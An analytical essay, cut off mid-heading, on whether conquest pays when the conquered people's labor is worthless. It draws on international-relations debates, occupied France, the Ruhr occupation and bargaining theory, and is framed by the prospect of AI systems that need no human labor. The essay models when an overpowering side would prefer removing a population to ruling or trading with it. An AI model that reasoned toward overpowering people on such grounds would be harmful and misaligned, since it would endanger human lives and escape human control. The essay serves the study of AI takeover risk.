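# Whether conquest pays once the conquered population's labor is worthless

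## What it means for conquest to pay

Scholars of international relations have argued for more than a century over whether a country can profit by seizing another country's economy. The conqueror gains land, mines, factories and a tax base. It also gains a population that may fight, strike, hide its goods or work badly, and it has to pay soldiers and police to control that population. In the narrow sense common in this literature, conquest pays when extraction (the output, money, labor and resources that the conqueror takes) exceeds the cost of holding the territory. In a wider sense, the costs also include seizing the territory and any harm other states inflict in return.

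Most of the debate over whether conquest pays has been about conquerors who want the conquered people's work. But some conquerors have little use for it, because they want an oil field that needs few workers, for example, or land they mean to farm themselves. AI could make this situation far more common, since a system able to run, repair and expand its own hardware and supply chains might gain nothing from the labor of people it had overpowered. Labor is worthless in this sense when its product is worth no more to the stronger side than the cost of keeping and controlling the worker, so even the labor of skilled and diligent people can be worthless. The question is which costs of conquest come from needing people's work and compliance, which have other sources, and how much of each remains once the work has no value.

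### The dispute

In *The Great Illusion*, the English journalist Norman Angell (1910) argued against the belief, common among European statesmen, that a nation grows richer by taking territory. His central point was that annexation leaves property with its existing owners, as it did when Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France. A critic in the *Daily Mail* had put the province's cash value at $330 million and its revenue at $40 million a year. Angell replied that the province paid the imperial treasury just over $5 million, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and that holding it cost Germany more than that.

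Angell thought that confiscating property would hurt the conqueror through the banks. He argued that European finance had become so interdependent that if Germany seized English shares, ships or mines, the damage to its own finances would exceed the value of what it took. He considered tribute economically impossible for similar reasons. He thought bond prices settled the matter, because investors paid 96 for Belgium's three percent bonds and only 82 for Germany's, which they would probably not have done if they expected a German army to seize Belgian wealth.

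This evidence is weaker than Angell believed. The Alsace figure shows what Germany took from people it was turning into citizens, and a harsher ruler might have taken far more. The bond prices show only what investors expected, and a German army occupied Belgium four years later.

Angell argued that an invader could not destroy England's trade altogether without first destroying its population. He called that "not practicable" and, because the invader would lose his own market, "commercially suicidal". The first reason depends on how hard it is to use force, and the second on what living people are worth to the conqueror as workers and customers. If force became easy to use and the people became useless to the conqueror, neither reason would protect them.

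Later liberals put less weight on credit and more on what rich countries produce. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, restated their case after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. As a country develops, it earns less from land, minerals and unskilled labor and more from education and capital. Its own workers become expensive, while the price of commodities has tended to fall. Occupying a foreign population takes many soldiers and yields basic goods that the occupier could have bought. Gartzke argues that developed states therefore mostly buy these goods, and that when they use force, it is more often over another government's policies than over its land. The argument depends partly on soldiers being expensive, so anything that made policing an occupied population cheap would weaken it.

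Another objection, the quagmire view, is that nationalism has made modern populations too stubborn to exploit. This objection doesn't depend on what the conqueror could buy elsewhere. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, describes two losses that the view predicts. The conqueror spends heavily to put down uprisings, and it collects less because people strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly. According to Brooks, many scholars had accepted the view without examining it.

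Van Evera (1990), in *Primed for Peace*, applied the argument to high-technology economies. He argued that these economies need a free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers, which a conqueror's police would have to forbid because they also spread subversive ideas. The conqueror could either allow them and lose political control, or ban them and impoverish the territory. Van Evera granted that older heavy industry had survived such repression, citing the fairly high production that the Nazis sustained in France and Czechoslovakia.

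The political scientist Peter Liberman rejected the quagmire view in an article, *The Spoils of Conquest* (1993), and a book, *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He argued that ruthless invaders can repress opposition in an industrial society and compel the defeated to collaborate. Rich countries have more to take, and on his account resistance falls as the conqueror becomes more ruthless. He drew his evidence from five twentieth-century occupations, including Nazi rule in Western Europe. In *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, Alex Danchev reports Liberman's overall estimate that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

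According to Brooks, Liberman also answered Van Evera by arguing that computers and cameras help the police at least as much as they help dissidents. He added that people who no longer grow their own food are easy to coerce, because the conqueror can tell them to work or starve. This second point is hard to dispute, but it holds only if the conqueror wants their work.

Liberman seems to have won the argument about resistance. Brooks questions how representative the five cases are but calls the book a compelling corrective, and even Gartzke, who leans to the liberal side, notes that modern studies give the nationalist quagmire argument little support. Brooks thinks the conquest of an advanced economy may disappoint the conqueror even without resistance. Much of its machinery is of little use without the people trained to operate it. Investors will not fund risky new products under a ruler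 who cannot credibly promise to leave their profits alone. Engineers are harder to supervise than laborers, because a foreman cannot easily see whether an engineer is solving a problem or idling, and the more closely he watches her, the less she is likely to invent. Firms have also spread their production across borders, so an invader who captures a car transmission factory still lacks the engine and the body panels.

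Brooks deduced these conclusions without measuring an actual conquest, and he says none of them need be decisive alone. Most of them are about the value of people's skills and ideas, so a conqueror with no use for human labor would lose nothing if the engineers stopped working. The point about scattered production would still hold for a conqueror that depended on foreign suppliers.

### The items of the account

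The arguments so far concern six items, two of them gains and four of them costs:

- Resource rents, meaning income from land, minerals or energy above the cost of producing it. The local people's willingness to work matters little to them.
- The output of labor, beyond what the workers need for their own keep, so far as the conqueror can take it.
- Repression cost, which is what the conqueror spends on policing, garrisons and punishment.
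- Lost cooperation, the output that the conqueror forgoes because people strike, sabotage, flee, work slowly or stop innovating.
- The cost of the fighting that seizes the territory.
- Outside retaliation, such as sanctions, hostile alliances or a war with a third state.

Liberman counts the first four and leaves out the last two. He also leaves out two possible gains, the neutralizing of a hostile neighbor and the military usefulness of the territory itself. Brooks quotes his list of exclusions and his concession that conquest typically does not pay once the cost of seizing territory and the actions of rival states are counted. Liberman wanted to know whether an industrial economy repays its occupier apart from those costs. He asked because, if it does, peace depends entirely on the excluded items, that is, on deterrence, alliances against aggressors and the expense of modern war.

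Danchev found the definition too narrow and the result misleading. In his Times Higher Education review, he pointed out that two of Liberman's own examples led to wider conflict. The invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War against Germany, and Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to a clash with the United States. This is a fair criticism of the book's answer to its title question. But the narrow definition is useful for the question of worthless labor, because it separates the costs of living off a population from the costs imposed by armies and rival states. A defending army is no easier to beat when the population's labor is worthless.

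Liberman's sum is also limited because, as Brooks notes, he studied only conquests in which the conqueror tried to extract something from the society it held. A conqueror can also take territory by removal, expelling or killing its people instead of ruling them. Removal ends the output of their labor, but it also ends the cost of repression and the losses from noncooperation, because nobody remains to police or to go on strike. Angell ruled this option out in a sentence. Once labor has no value, the comparison has to include removal as well as trade and rule.

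### A constructed example

The following numbers are an illustration. They come from no historical case, and their only purpose is to show how the items interact.

Suppose a strong state has a weak neighbor whose resource rents are worth 40. The neighbor's people produce a surplus of 100 beyond what they need to live on if their labor is valuable, and 0 if it is worthless. A conqueror who rules them can extract half of that surplus and loses the other half to poor cooperation. Repression costs 15. A conqueror who removes them gets the rents plus another 10, the value of the land and resources the people had been using themselves. If the strong state trades peacefully instead, it gains 60 when the neighbor's labor is valuable and 20 when it is not.

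When force is costly, fighting costs 20 and removal costs another 15. When force is cheap, each costs 5. For example, when labor is valuable and force is costly, rule brings in 40 in rents and 50 in extracted labor. Subtracting 15 for repression and 20 for fighting leaves 55.

| Force | Labor | Trade | Rule | Removal | Best for the strong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Valuable | 60 | 55 | 15 | Trade |
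| Costly | Worthless | 20 | 5 | 15 | Trade |
| Cheap | Valuable | 60 | 70 | 40 | Rule |
| Cheap | Worthless | 20 | 20 | 40 | Removal |

By Liberman's narrow standard, conquest pays in every row, since rents alone exceed the repression cost. It never makes a loss even when the cost of fighting is included. The strong state still prefers trade in the first two rows because trade brings in more. Liberman answered the question of whether conquest pays, while the liberals were often arguing about whether it pays more than the alternative.

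In this example, whether conquest happens depends on the cost of force, and the value of labor determines what happens to the conquered. We need to test this against history.

The conqueror keeps the people rather than removing them when the value of the labor it can extract, plus the cost of removal, exceeds the cost of repression plus the value of the resources the people use. The cost of fighting doesn't affect this choice because the conqueror bears it either way. In this example, repression and the people's own use of resources total 25. With cheap force, removal costs 5, so the conqueror keeps the people only if it can extract more than 20 from their labor. With costly force, the threshold is 10. Removal can therefore become the better option for the conqueror while the people's labor still has some value.

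The first half of the lesson is less certain because it depends on the two trade figures. If trade with a population whose labor is worthless yielded 10 instead of 20, removal would yield more than trade even when force is costly. If it yielded 45, trade would remain the best choice even when force is cheap. The table also assumes no outside retaliation. When force is cheap and labor is valuable, an expected loss of more than 10 from retaliation would make trade the best choice again. Where labor is worthless, the expected loss would have to exceed 20, because the strong state has less trade to lose by attacking.

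### Why profitable conquest need not mean war

Even if conquest is more profitable than trade, that alone does not explain a war, because the weaker side can see the attack coming and offer the attacker some of what it wants. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) turned this observation into a model that political scientists have used ever since, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied it to humans and AI systems.

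Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, so on average war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Suppose they agree instead to a split that gives A the share x and B the share 1 − x. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means that x must be less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − a and p + b to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which has width a + b (less any part that would fall below 0 or above 1), so it exists whenever fighting is costly.

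In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a war.

The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half. And the thing in dispute must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks all three usually hold, and he proposes two other causes of war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misstate. The second is that sometimes no agreement will last, because one side would gain by breaking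 it later.

The existence of a bargaining range does not guarantee the weaker side a good bargain. If A is the stronger side, it will accept nothing below p − a, so the most B can keep is 1 − p + a. That maximum falls as A becomes more likely to win or as A's costs fall. Suppose in the $100 example A could fight for $5 while B still had to pay $20. War would now be worth $45 to A, and the most B could keep would drop from $70 to $55. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so a more valuable prize has the same effect as cheaper weapons.

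The same reasoning applies to the constructed example if the trade figure is negotiable. Suppose labor is worthless and the strong state is certain to win (p = 1). The territory is worth 50 to the strong state, 40 in rents and 10 in what the people use. The most the people can keep is what it would cost the state to defeat and remove them. When force is costly, that is 35, and the original terms of trade would leave them 30. When force is cheap, it is 10, so they could still buy peace, but only by giving up all the rents and living on what they already used. If force became cheaper still, the strong state would want part of that too, and people who expected this would have little reason to trust a settlement made today.

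## Occupied France, 1940–1944: valuable labor under coercion

Germany defeated France in six weeks in the spring of 1940 and, almost certain to win if the fighting continued, imposed a lopsided armistice on June 22. France kept its own government, which Marshal Philippe Pétain led from the town of Vichy. That government had an army of 100,000 men and controlled economic policy in most of the country, but in exchange France had to pay Germany. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, ruled the north and west through its army, and left the south to Vichy until November 1942.

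France had the second largest industrial economy on the continent, but Hitler's government at first wanted little from its factories because it expected a short war and planned to turn France back into a mainly agricultural country. Germany abandoned that plan in the winter of 1941–42, when it failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly and began to mobilize everything it controlled. Although French workers were no more skilled in 1943 than in 1940, their labor was worth more to Germany because Germany had become desperate.

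### How Germany collected

Germany's first gains from occupying France were loot. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) cites the historian Alan Milward's estimate that Germany seized goods worth 154 billion francs at 1938 prices. About a third was military equipment, and most of the seizures came in 1940. After that, Germany mostly bought what it wanted, under arrangements that made the French pay.

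Germany began exploiting the French economy by paying its advancing army's expenses in special banknotes that nobody could spend in Germany. The Banque de France, the French central bank, had to exchange these notes for francs and charge the cost to the French government. Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark. This overvalued the mark by about half, based on the dollar rates of June 1940, and made French goods very cheap for Germans.

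The largest sums came from occupation charges. Victors had made defeated countries pay for their occupation before, but Germany demanded 400 million francs a day, far more than its forces in France cost. The Banque de France created the money and credited it to a German account, which left the French state in debt to its own central bank. German officials used the account to order trucks or aircraft from French firms, which received valid francs. Pierre Arnoult, a French inspector of finances, later remarked that the Germans had always paid correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French. The goods went to Germany or its armies.

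At first the Germans could not spend the money as fast as it came in. In May 1941 they cut the charge to 300 million francs a day, partly in return for French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan companies. In December 1942, with the war in the east going badly, they raised it to 500 million.

Ordinary trade ran through a clearing agreement. When a German importer bought French goods, the Banque de France paid the French exporter in francs and kept a claim on Germany in marks. French purchases of German goods were supposed to offset these claims, but Germany sent too little in return, and by the end of 1943 it owed France 118.8 billion francs.

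So much new money threatened to set off rapid inflation, which would have reduced the value of the German account. To prevent this, Vichy's officials froze wages, controlled prices and pressed the banks to buy government bonds, which returned francs to the state. Short-term bonds made up a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 and 90 percent by the end of 1943. According to White's later chapter on the subject, *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, the government covered 30 percent of the payments with taxes, 36 percent with debt and 34 percent by creating money. Its finance ministers remembered the inflation of the 1920s and wanted to protect bondholders. One of them also thought that an accommodating French government would be easier to bear than direct German rule.

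Germany took workers as well as goods. It held more than 900,000 French prisoners of war until late 1942 and used them as labor. In June 1942 Vichy's prime minister, Pierre Laval, announced an exchange in which one prisoner would come home for every three workers who went to Germany. The exchange did not satisfy the Germans. A decree that September made men aged 18 to 50 and many unmarried women liable for conscription. In February 1943 Vichy created a compulsory labor service that called up men born from 1920 through 1922. By the fall of 1943, 649,000 French civilians and 739,000 prisoners were in Germany, together about a tenth of the French labor force.

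### What Germany gained

Occhino and colleagues give the payments for each year. The figures include the trade credits and leave out the looting.

| Year | Payments (billions of francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (to the liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because official GDP omits a black market that may have been worth another 15 to 20 percent. Adjusted for inflation, the payments total 111 percent of French GDP in 1939. By comparison, the indemnity that Germany imposed on France in 1871 was 25 percent of a year's GDP, and the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War, on which it defaulted, were about 83 percent.

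White puts the total at 147 percent of 1939 GDP, including loot. About three quarters of what Germany took therefore came from goods and services that the French produced after their defeat. Germany needed only soldiers and trains for the seizures of 1940, but for the rest it needed the French to keep working.

If we set aside the cost of the war and the enemies it brought, Germany gained far more from ruling France than it could have from peaceful trade. In the late 1930s, France's exports to the entire world came to between 7 and 11 percent of its national income. During the occupation, Germany took several times that share and gave almost nothing back.

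Scherner and White report in the *Introduction* to a volume on the German exploitation of Europe that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. By 1943, half the French workforce was working for the German war effort.

### What it cost the French

The payments measure Germany's gain. To estimate the French loss, Occhino and colleagues built a model of the French economy, of a type that economists use to study war finance. Identical households choose each year how much to work, consume and save, so as to maximize their satisfaction over time. They know the future, and they value next year's satisfaction at 0.98 of this year's. Output depends on capital k and labor n:

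y = k^0.33 × (A n)^0.67

where A is the level of technology. Each year's output goes to private consumption, investment, net exports or government purchases, and what Germany took counts as government purchases. A larger payment therefore squeezes consumption and investment at once, and the lost investment leaves less capital for the following year. The model represents the prisoners and drafted workers by reducing the time that households have available.

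The economists estimated that making up for the wartime loss would have taken 20 percent extra consumption every year for twenty years. Examined separately, government spending, which includes Vichy's own as well as the payments to Germany, accounted for 16.3 points, the loss of prisoners and drafted workers for 3.1, and wage and price controls for 2.5. Compensating people over five years would have taken 54 percent of annual consumption. In the final version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008) call their estimates lower bounds because the model assumes that markets work smoothly wherever policy does not interfere, and real markets would have added to the damage.

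France borrowed part of the money, and government debt rose from 98 percent of GDP in 1939 to 216 percent in 1944. The economists also tested whether Vichy could have avoided this borrowing by taxing more heavily during the war. In the model, Vichy's best option was to tax both wages and capital income at 57 percent. Higher rates shrank the economy so much that they made the problem worse, and even 57 percent left part of the bill unpaid. An occupier who meant to stay for decades could not have counted on collecting as much each year as Germany did in 1943.

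### Why so few Germans were needed

The Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule* (2008), a summary of the final study, says that fewer than 40,000 Germans, over-age or unfit men, administered France until 1943. The historian Tony Judt gave a lower figure of 1,500 administrators and 6,000 German police for a country of about 40 million people. The French originally paid 400 million francs a day, or 10,000 francs for each of the 40,000.

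The larger number is disputed because it leaves out most of the army. Anderson (2021), in *Were there really only 40,000 German troops in France in Spring 1942?*, a thread on a military history forum, counts roughly 25 divisions under Germany's western command that June. Many of these soldiers were there to meet an invasion from Britain, so their cost belongs mostly to the war with outside powers. But they would also have been available against an uprising, and the French knew it. Even if we count the cost of 300,000 soldiers as repression, the 300 million francs a day that France was then paying came to 1,000 francs, or 50 marks, for each of them. That is far more than it takes to feed and pay a soldier, so repression cost Germany only a fraction of what it collected.

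Germany could manage with so few people because the French state did most of the governing. French officials collected the taxes, issued the ration cards and drafted the workers, and French police helped round up Jews for deportation. White adds that the Germans held back the French fascists, who would have antagonized people otherwise willing to go along with the occupation.

Most French officials and much of the public also thought that Germany had won, and people who expected the occupier to stay had good reason to come to terms with him. Bond prices are evidence of this belief. Until early 1943, investors paid about the same for Vichy's bonds as for comparable bonds of the republic it had replaced. They then began to pay more for the republic's bonds, which a liberated France was more likely to honor.

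Firms and workers needed an income, and Germany had money to spend. The cheap franc made selling to Germany attractive to firms, and German authorities in France paid higher wages than French companies could legally offer. Committees allocated raw materials, so a factory owner who refused German orders could not easily stay in business without the state's help. Food was also scarce, so few people in the cities could afford to lose a job. By 1943–44 the bread ration was 70 percent of prewar consumption, fat 31 percent and meat 18 percent.

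The occupiers backed all this with the threat of violence. In October 1941, after resisters killed the German commander in Nantes, they shot 48 hostages. The prisoners of war also gave Germany leverage, since it could offer their return as a reward.

### Liberman's case for coercion

Liberman thought that economic development gives an occupier more ways to apply pressure and gives the occupied more reason to collaborate. In France, for example, the Germans could draw on a single account at the central bank, whereas an army living off a country of peasant farms has to search barns. The buying, shipping and taxing in France then went through existing channels.

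Evidence from outside France gives this some support. Scherner and White report that Germany mobilized the more developed occupied countries more thoroughly than the poorer ones, though German policy was far more murderous in the east, which complicates the comparison. Development was clearly not the only influence. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark, also a developed country, delivered about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute such differences to politics.

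Liberman measures how much a conquest adds to the conqueror's strength by dividing the rate at which the conqueror extracts resources abroad by the rate at which it mobilizes its own. He calls this ratio cumulativity. If a government devotes 60 percent of its own output to war and takes 30 percent of a conquered country's output, cumulativity is 50 percent, and a captured factory adds half as much to the war effort as a similar factory at home.

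If Germany was devoting 60 percent of its own output to the war, a figure chosen only for illustration, then the 37 percent of GDP it took from France in 1942 implies a cumulativity of about 60 percent, and the 1943 figure implies more than 90. But these are percentages of a GDP that was shrinking under the occupation. Over the roughly four years and two months of occupation, the 111 percent of prewar GDP that Germany took averages about 27 percent a year, which lowers cumulativity to about 45 percent. That is close to Liberman's overall judgment that a vassal is worth about half an ally.

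Conquest paid in only some of his other cases. He found that the German occupation of Belgium in 1914–1918 brought no significant gain, and he attributed this to a lack of ruthlessness. He counts the Japanese empire of 1910–1945 among the conquests that paid. The French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, where German workers refused to work, did not pay in its first phase.

### Where cooperation failed

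White estimates that French output had fallen 25 percent by 1943 and 47 percent by 1944, when France was again a battlefield. Milward's older estimate was a fall of about a third by 1943. On the quagmire view, resistance would explain much of the decline, but Liberman attributes it to shortages of raw materials.

A rough calculation supports Liberman. Allowing for the black market reduces White's estimate of the fall in output from 25 percent to between 10 and 14 percent, and Milward's from a third to between 20 and 23 percent. Annexation, war deaths and the prison camps cut the French workforce from 16.4 million to about 14.1 million. With the production function that Occhino and colleagues use, a loss of that size lowers output by about 10 percent even if everyone who remains works as before. The rest of the fall is between almost nothing and 13 percent of prewar output. Coal shortages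 and worn-out machines must account for some of that, so sabotage and slow work together probably reduced French output by less than a tenth.

However, people worked less than they might have. In a version of the model with free wages, those who remained would have worked enough extra hours to keep output roughly level. In reality, their pay lost 40 percent of its purchasing power between 1939 and 1944, and they did not work those extra hours. The economists attribute this partly to low pay and partly to patriotism, but they cannot separate the two effects with their model. Either way, Germany's demands reduced the supply of labor it meant to profit from.

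Evasion was a bigger problem for Germany than sabotage. The black market, which amounted to 15 to 20 percent of GDP, consisted of goods that people had produced and hidden from the authorities. Evasion was probably easiest for farmers, who could hold back some of the food they grew. In the Netherlands, Scherner and White report, clandestine production made up 20 to 25 percent of farm output. This fits the claim that industrial workers are easier to control. Germany still obtained some of the hidden goods. German soldiers bought on the black market and sent goods home, and Historia describes German purchasing agencies that used Parisian gangs to force reluctant sellers to accept their terms.

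The labor draft met the most open refusal. Workers who would make trucks for Germany near their homes were much less willing to do so in a German city under Allied bombing. White describes many young people fleeing to avoid the draft and joining the Resistance. The number of French civilians working in Germany rose from about 135,000 in November 1942 to 649,000 in the fall of 1943, then barely grew, reaching 655,000 by August 1944. Flight was only one reason for the slowdown. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wanted French workers to stay in French factories and exempted whole plants from the draft, while Fritz Sauckel, who ran the draft, wanted them in Germany. Some German officials, including Speer, had feared from the start that deporting workers would provoke flight and armed resistance.

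### Easy to conquer and easy to hold

Brooks doubts that Liberman's cases are representative because of how Liberman selected them. A country whose people will make great sacrifices to repel an invader may never come under enough control for extraction to begin, so it drops out of the comparison. The countries that remain may already have been docile. Brooks suggests that some of what made France easy to conquer in 1940 also made it easy to occupy, and he doubts that the Nazis would have had such an easy time in Britain. He also mentions Vietnam from 1946 to 1975 and Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 as countries whose people fought too hard to be controlled this way.

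Brooks is right that we cannot use the French figures to estimate what an occupier would collect from a randomly chosen industrial country. *Victory without peace*, a study of how conquests end, makes the related point that decisive defeat often brings peace on the victor's terms but sometimes only begins a guerrilla war. Still, as Brooks acknowledges, would-be conquerors also prefer easy targets, so Liberman's sample may resemble the conquests states are most tempted to try.

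France's earlier wars with Germany weaken the objection, because they suggest that the French were not compliant by temperament. They fought for four years in the First World War, and in 1870 they kept fighting after a defeat as sudden as that of 1940. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that domestic political rivalries and the international situation kept French nationalism from turning into wholesale resistance. Norway also fits Brooks's argument poorly. With Allied help and difficult terrain, it held out for two months, longer than France, yet Germany extracted resources from it at a higher rate. A quick defeat can also result from the attacker's strength, in which case it is weak evidence about how the population will behave afterward.

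But if circumstances explain French compliance, ruthlessness cannot be the whole explanation. Liberman's theory predicts less resistance as the occupier becomes harsher, yet French resistance grew in 1943, just after Germany forced Vichy to conscript young men for labor. The German army at Stalingrad had surrendered two weeks before the compulsory labor service began, so the French were losing their fear of a permanent German victory just as conscription gave young men a new reason to flee. We cannot tell from the French case how much each contributed to the resistance. Even as resistance grew, Germany took a larger share of French output in 1943 than in any other year.

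## The Ruhr, 1923–1924: workers who refused to work

On January 11, 1923, seventeen years before Germany began living off the French economy, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr to collect what Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The Ruhr was the center of German coal mining and steelmaking, but its people refused to help the occupiers. That year the occupiers and their allies received less than half as much coal as Germany had delivered in 1922.

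In 1921 the victors of the First World War set Germany's debt to them at 132 billion gold marks. Germany could pay part of it in goods, but French manufacturers did not want the competition. According to Guy Greer's *The Ruhr-Lorraine Industrial Problem* (1925), France had credit to order 950 million gold marks' worth of German goods in 1922 and ordered less than 300 million, most of it coal and coke. French ironworks in Lorraine needed Ruhr coke for their furnaces.

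France also wanted security against Germany, an aim that did not depend on coal. Conan Fischer's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) describes how the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, expected Germany to fall to pieces by March or April. Many in France feared another German invasion, and a ruined Germany could not launch one soon.

### How the resistance worked

Germany was too weak to fight, so its chancellor, Wilhelm Cuno, called for passive resistance. Fischer says the campaign began in the Ruhr's labor movement and spread to public officials and business. Bera (2002), in *Hope Springs Infernal*, says the association of iron and steel industrialists played the leading role. In both accounts, unlike in most strikes, workers and employers were on the same side.

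According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the government let people choose how to resist, asking them to use their own knowledge of how things worked. The railways refused to cooperate, and coal companies moved their offices to Hamburg, where the occupiers could not reach their files or staff. Germany stopped all coal deliveries to France. The French arrested and expelled local officials who refused to cooperate. Century Ireland's *Tensions rise in the Ruhr as Germans opt for passive resistance* describes an order giving the officials' families four days to follow them.

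People could afford to refuse to work because the German parliament voted money for the resistance and the government covered the costs of idle mines and factories.

Greer gives the output of the Ruhr month by month, in thousands of metric tons:

| Month | Coal | Coke | Coal as share of 1922 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 (monthly average) | 8,046 | 2,083 | 100% |
| January 1923 | 7,722 | 2,129 | 96% |
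| February | 6,359 | 1,723 | 79% |
| March | 5,874 | 1,619 | 73% |
| April | 3,819 | 768 | 47% |
| May | 2,642 | 507 | 33% |
| June | 2,099 | 427 | 26% |
| July | 1,766 | 353 | 22% |
| August | 1,564 | 276 | 19% |
| September | 1,727 | 265 | 21% |
| October | 2,299 | 292 | 29% |
| November | 1,956 | 362 | 24% |
| December | 4,294 | 628 | 53% |
| January 1924 | 6,490 | 1,193 | 81% |
| February | 7,582 | 1,442 | 94% |
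| March | 8,032 | not given | 100% |

Output fell more slowly than it would have in an ordinary strike, because the miners did not have to stop digging coal to keep it from France. The steepest fall came in April. The occupiers probably caused some of the decline by sealing the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany, which cut the mines off from their German customers.

According to figures the British government gave Parliament (Hansard, 1924), Germany delivered an average of 1,505,000 tons of coal a month to the Allies in 1922, counting coke as its equivalent in coal. From January to September 1923, the Allies obtained about 548,000 tons a month. Italy, which Germany was still supplying, received 130,000 tons of that, leaving little more than 400,000 for France and Belgium.

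Greer had worked on coal deliveries for the Reparation Commission, the Allied body that supervised Germany's payments. He writes that during the resistance the occupiers could do almost nothing except carry off coal and coke already at the mines. They never seriously considered running the mines with forced labor or soldiers, because the industry was too big and they had almost nobody who could direct the technical work.

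### Why the resistance ended

The resistance was ruinously expensive for Germany. Tax receipts plunged just as the government took on the cost of the idle mines and factories, and it printed money to cover the gap. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks in January 1923 and 4.2 trillion in November. The occupiers' blockade disrupted food supplies, and Fischer writes that 300,000 starving children had to leave for farms in unoccupied Germany. Food riots broke out across the Ruhr.

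The common front of workers and employers also weakened. Bera finds that over the summer individual Ruhr industrialists increasingly acted independently of their association, which kept its hard line. Gustav Stresemann, who had replaced Cuno as chancellor in August, called off the resistance on September 26.

In March the occupiers had set up their own railway administration, the Régie, with French and Belgian staff. This reduced the leverage of the railwaymen who refused to work for them, but France had no comparable substitute for the miners and their engineers.

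Coal output did not recover when the German government gave up its campaign. It fell from October to November, then more than doubled in December, after the mine owners signed an agreement on November 23 to resume deliveries. They signed with the Inter-Allied Mission for the Control of Factories and Mines, which a French general had created by decree on the first day of the occupation, as German History in Documents and Images records. Even after defeating the government's campaign, France needed the owners to cooperate. Some local authorities had come to terms sooner. Time reported that Essen, Dortmund and several other towns had agreed to pay their share of the occupation's costs.

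The occupiers gained very little coal in 1923. France, Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg received 7.6 million tons that year, against 18.1 million in 1922. From October 1923 to January 1924, deliveries averaged 996,000 tons a month, still a third below the 1922 level. France and Luxembourg received slightly less coke in 1924 than in 1922. Greer concluded that the occupation had been "worse than useless" as a way of getting coal.

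Britain and the United States then limited what France could do with its victory. France's finances were deteriorating, and it turned for help to both countries, which did not want it to dominate Europe. The resulting Dawes Report recommended that Germany resume paying reparations, on condition that France leave the Ruhr.

### Whether more ruthlessness would have worked

Brooks reports that Liberman attributes the failure of the first phase to a lack of ruthlessness. The end of the resistance gives this some support, because people gave in as hardship grew. The French also used much less coercion than Germany did in France twenty years later. For example, they did not conscript the miners.

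But the occupation was not mild. Fischer describes military law, expulsions, a blockade that wrecked the local economy and ferocious reprisals for the few violent attacks. In *The Ruhr crisis 1923-1924*, he calls the occupation an abortive attempt to extract reparations by force. Greer's evidence is another problem for Liberman, because if the occupiers lacked the staff to direct forced labor, greater brutality would have helped them only if it had also frightened German engineers and managers into working for them.

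It might have done so, since French engineers and managers did work for Germany after 1940. The more important difference is probably who controlled the workers' pay. Under Vichy, a worker who refused German orders could lose his livelihood, whereas in 1923 Berlin was beyond the French army's reach and paid people to refuse. The threat Liberman describes, that people must work or starve, has little force while somebody else is feeding them. It became effective in the Ruhr when inflation destroyed the value of Berlin's support.

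### Refusal and dependence

The best-known explanation of how refusal can defeat a ruler is the American political scientist Gene Sharp's theory of consent. As Martin and Varney summarize it in *Nonviolence theory* (2003), rulers have power because their subjects consent to obey, so subjects can bring a ruler down by actively withdrawing that consent, but not by grumbling in private. In 1973 Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action in three groups: protest and persuasion; noncooperation, such as strikes, boycotts and refusal to pay taxes; and intervention, such as sit-ins and physical obstruction.

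France needed the Ruhr miners' labor rather than their consent. The miners had never accepted French rule, and France could manage without their approval as long as the coal arrived. The strike hurt France because its furnaces needed coke that it could not produce without German labor. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy. The Ruhr illustrates this point, since a miner's ability to stay on strike depended on his employer, the railways and the treasury in Berlin.

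Sharp's theory has a more serious gap when labor is worthless. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that an oppressor may want people gone rather than exploited. Such an oppressor has no reason to fear that they will stop working. Galtung also emphasized social distance. Soldiers who see their victims as less than human are unlikely to feel ashamed when those victims suffer without fighting back.

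The political scientist Ralph Summy argues in his essay on ruthless opponents in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* that a ruler can be as ruthless toward people he does not need as toward people he considers subhuman. Summy thinks both conditions are present in most cases of brutality. But they call for different remedies, because contact and sympathy may reduce contempt but do not make a ruler need anyone's work.

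### Acting through other people

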